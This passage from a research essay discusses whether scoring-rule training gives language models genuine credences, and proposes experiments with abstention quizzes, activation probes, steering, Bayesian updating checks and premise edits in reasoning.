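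An experiment could test this directly. Suppose that a model states 0.9 before training on questions it gets right 60% of the time, and states 0.6 after training. Researchers could give it a quiz where a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. If training has changed the model's credence, it should answer these questions before training and abstain afterwards. If training has changed only its reports, it should keep answering. The quiz should not ask for a probability, because a model that has just written "0.6" could simply apply the rule to that number. Comparing the model with a copy trained on correctness alone would show how much of any change comes from reinforcement learning in general.

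No study of a model trained with a scoring rule appears to have done this. The closest is *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model while it carried out tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. Four versions of a Brier-based reward raised the AUROC of its confidence in the first steps of a task by 0.05 to 0.10. Average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while the success rate was 0.057 per step, so much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare.

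These figures show how well the agent's confidence predicted success, but not whether it changed its plan when its confidence was low. An agent that acted on a credence would search for more information when another fact could change its decision. If it should act when its confidence is above 50%, one more article is usually more useful at 55% than at 95%. Researchers could count its searches at each level of confidence, before and after training.

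### A signal inside the model before the number

Researchers can fit a probe to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token. If the probe predicts the model's stated confidence before the model writes it, the activations already contained the relevant information.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a model with ordinary post-training. The model read a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then rated its confidence. A probe could predict the rating from the activations at the line break after the answer, before the model had reached the place for the rating. These activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10%. The stated confidence therefore draws on more than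 how readily the model produced the answer.

The signal that predicts a model's stated confidence may not be the model's best information about whether its answer is right. Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), found one direction in the activations that tracks how often answers are right and another that tracks stated confidence. Position along the accuracy direction had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share of right answers. But the two directions were nearly at right angles, so activations could change a lot along one and very little along the other. A model could state 90% confidence while its accuracy signal indicated 60%.

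Scoring-rule training might connect the reported probability to the accuracy signal. Damani and colleagues suggest that shared representations help RLCR transfer to new subjects, which would support this, but their suggestion is only a hypothesis. They probed a model trained on correctness alone, so the probe cannot show what RLCR changed.

Training does not always connect stated confidence to such a state. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Qwen3-14B on trivia with a reward like that of Damani and colleagues. Over 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. From the same starting point, supervised fine-tuning based on a probe of the model's activations reduced the ECE to 0.031. The activations evidently held information that training with the reward had not brought into the stated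 confidence. However, the reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned, and other models have learned from this reward.

Researchers could measure the angle between the accuracy and confidence directions before and after scoring-rule training. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits probes before and after a model solves a problem, and the same design would show when the accuracy signal appears. If training has connected the reported probability to an existing estimate, that probability should move closer to the accuracy signal that researchers could read before training. Training may instead have taught the model to recognise types of question and report a typical success rate for each, in which case the reported probability could improve without following that signal within each type.

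Even a close match would not settle whether the model has a credence, because a learned reporting skill would also need an internal source. Probes can also find information that the model never uses. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could read confidence from several places where changing the activations had no effect on the stated number. A probe trained to predict whether answers are right also learns from labels that the model never saw, so part of its success may come from those labels.

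Using a probe's output in the reward creates another problem. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) applies a Brier reward to a confidence estimate read from the model's activations, so the model doesn't have to state a number. This training may make the activations fit the estimator, and agreement with the estimator is then weak evidence that the model's underlying estimate has improved. To check, researchers would need a new probe and preferably also a decision made by the model.

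### Changing the signal

An intervention can show whether the model uses a signal. In activation steering, researchers subtract the average activations in low-confidence cases from those in high-confidence cases, then add the difference to the activations in new cases or subtract it from them.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues steered Gemma at the line break after the answer, and its stated confidence rose or fell as intended. They also put activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not lower stated confidence, so the swapped activations must carry information about confidence as well as about the answer.

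Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered the same model just before it answered and measured how often it abstained. Without steering, it abstained on 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. This is the best evidence so far that an internal signal related to confidence guides what a model does.

It is less clear that the signal is confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues built the steering direction by comparing cases in which the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with cases in which it was only slightly more probable, so the direction may represent a readiness to answer. In their statistical analysis, a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers accounts for 67% of the effect. But Gemma abstained exactly when the abstention option had the highest probability,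 so this shift is nearly the same as the decision it is meant to explain.

The two experiments also do not show that one signal controls both the model's report and its behavior. The steering that changed abstention took place just before the answer. When Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues steered at that position, stated confidence did not change, but it did when they steered after the answer. The tasks and steering directions differed, so these results don't prove that the signals are separate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues could predict both stated confidence and answer probability from activations before the answer, which they take as a sign of a richer shared representation.

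A better test would be to change one internal signal in a model trained with a scoring rule, then measure its report and a decision in separate runs. Suppose the model is packing for someone who wants an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.7, and steering lowers the model's stated chance from 0.8 to 0.6. If the signal also guides decisions, the model should now leave the umbrella out. If the report changes but the packing does not, the signal is part of a reporting skill.

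The test needs a control, because steering might make the model more cautious about everything. Lowering its credence in rain should not change its advice about whether to buy travel insurance against a strike. The control is especially important for forecasting because the existing studies changed a model's confidence in its own answers, and general certainty about answers is different from credence in a particular event such as rain.

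### Responding to new evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. In the town where it rains on 70% of days, the odds of rain are 7 to 3. Air pressure is low on 45 of every 70 rainy days but only 5 of every 30 dry ones, so low pressure is 3.86 times as common on rainy days. Multiplying the odds by 3.86 gives 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of rain. A model that moves only to 75% when the pressure is low gives that evidence too little weight, and one that moves to 99% gives it too much.

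A related check works without knowing the true chances. High and low pressure are equally common in this town, so the forecast before anyone looks at the barometer should be 70%, the average of the two later forecasts, 90% and 50%. A model that gives 80% beforehand is inconsistent, because its later forecasts will be lower on average.

Yamin and colleagues applied this check to the medical tasks by asking for probabilities with and without one fact about a patient. The models again had ordinary post-training, and their probabilities were typically much less consistent than those of a simple statistical model fitted to the true frequencies. Models whose decisions fitted their reports well were not necessarily more consistent. These results do not rule out credences, since people make such errors too.

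Good updating would not settle the matter either, because a system that had only learned to report well would also update its reports correctly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites work on fine-tuning models to update in a more Bayesian way. Scoring-rule training should also have this effect, because the best reports under a proper rule match the evidence and so always pass the averaging check. Training agents such as ALPHABET on several dates per event gives them practice at forecasting with more and less evidence, but it rewards only the forecasts.

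The test also has to include decisions. Researchers could give a trained model a weather report that mentions low pressure while it plans a trip, without asking it for a probability. In separate runs, they would measure how much the same report changes its stated chance of rain. If that chance rises from 0.7 to 0.9, plans that depend on a threshold of 0.8 should change, but plans with a threshold of 0.6 should not. Rewording the report without changing its content should change neither the stated chance nor the plans. A model that had learned only to associate the phrase "low pressure" with high numbers might fail when the report gave the barometer reading in figures instead.

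### Whether the written reasoning produces the number

A model that forecasts an election may list the polls and the incumbent's record before it writes "0.7". This text may not describe how the model reached its number. Bereket and Leskovec caution that calibrated predictions need not reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty. Training reinforces whatever text came before a number that scored well, including text that had no effect on the number.

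Smolin and Wilder tested how much the written reasoning affects the probability a model gives, using two models with ordinary post-training, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning without asking for a number, then sampled several probabilities after each piece. About half of the variance in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the probabilities for one case have a standard deviation of 0.10, those that follow the same reasoning would have one of about 0.07.

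These differences must come from the reasoning text, since everything else in the prompt was the same. The text also affected the model's decisions. Probabilities stated after a piece of reasoning generally predicted decisions made after that same piece better than decisions made after a different one. So the written reasoning seems to shape an estimate that the model uses for both its reports and its decisions, as one would expect if reasoning can change a credence.

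The stated probability and the vote might also both just repeat the conclusion of the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "this player is probably the werewolf", the model can turn "probably" into 0.75 and into a vote against the player, whatever arguments came before. Yaldiz and colleagues found that answers follow the text in this way. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer, the model nearly always gave that answer. To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the conclusion, researchers would have to cut the reasoning off before it reaches the conclusion.

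Some confidence does not depend on written reasoning. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues told Gemma to give only a rating, and still found a confidence signal after the answer. They found a signal in the same place in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length. Disrupting that signal had little effect, apparently because the written reasoning also contained the information. The RLCR model of Damani and colleagues remained fairly well calibrated on familiar questions when it left out its analysis, so the analysis cannot be the only source of its stated confidence.

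For a model trained with a scoring rule, the most informative experiment would change a single premise. Suppose the model reasons that incumbents in a certain region win 80% of the time, then states a probability of 0.75 for an incumbent there. Researchers could change the 80% to 40%, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model relies on the premise, its stated probability should fall, and so should the amount it bets on the incumbent in a separate run. An invented region would be best, because the model might rightly reject a false figure about a real one. If the probability stayed at 0.75, the premise was probably not a reason for it. If the probability fell but the bets did not, the reasoning would be affecting what the model reports but not how it acts.
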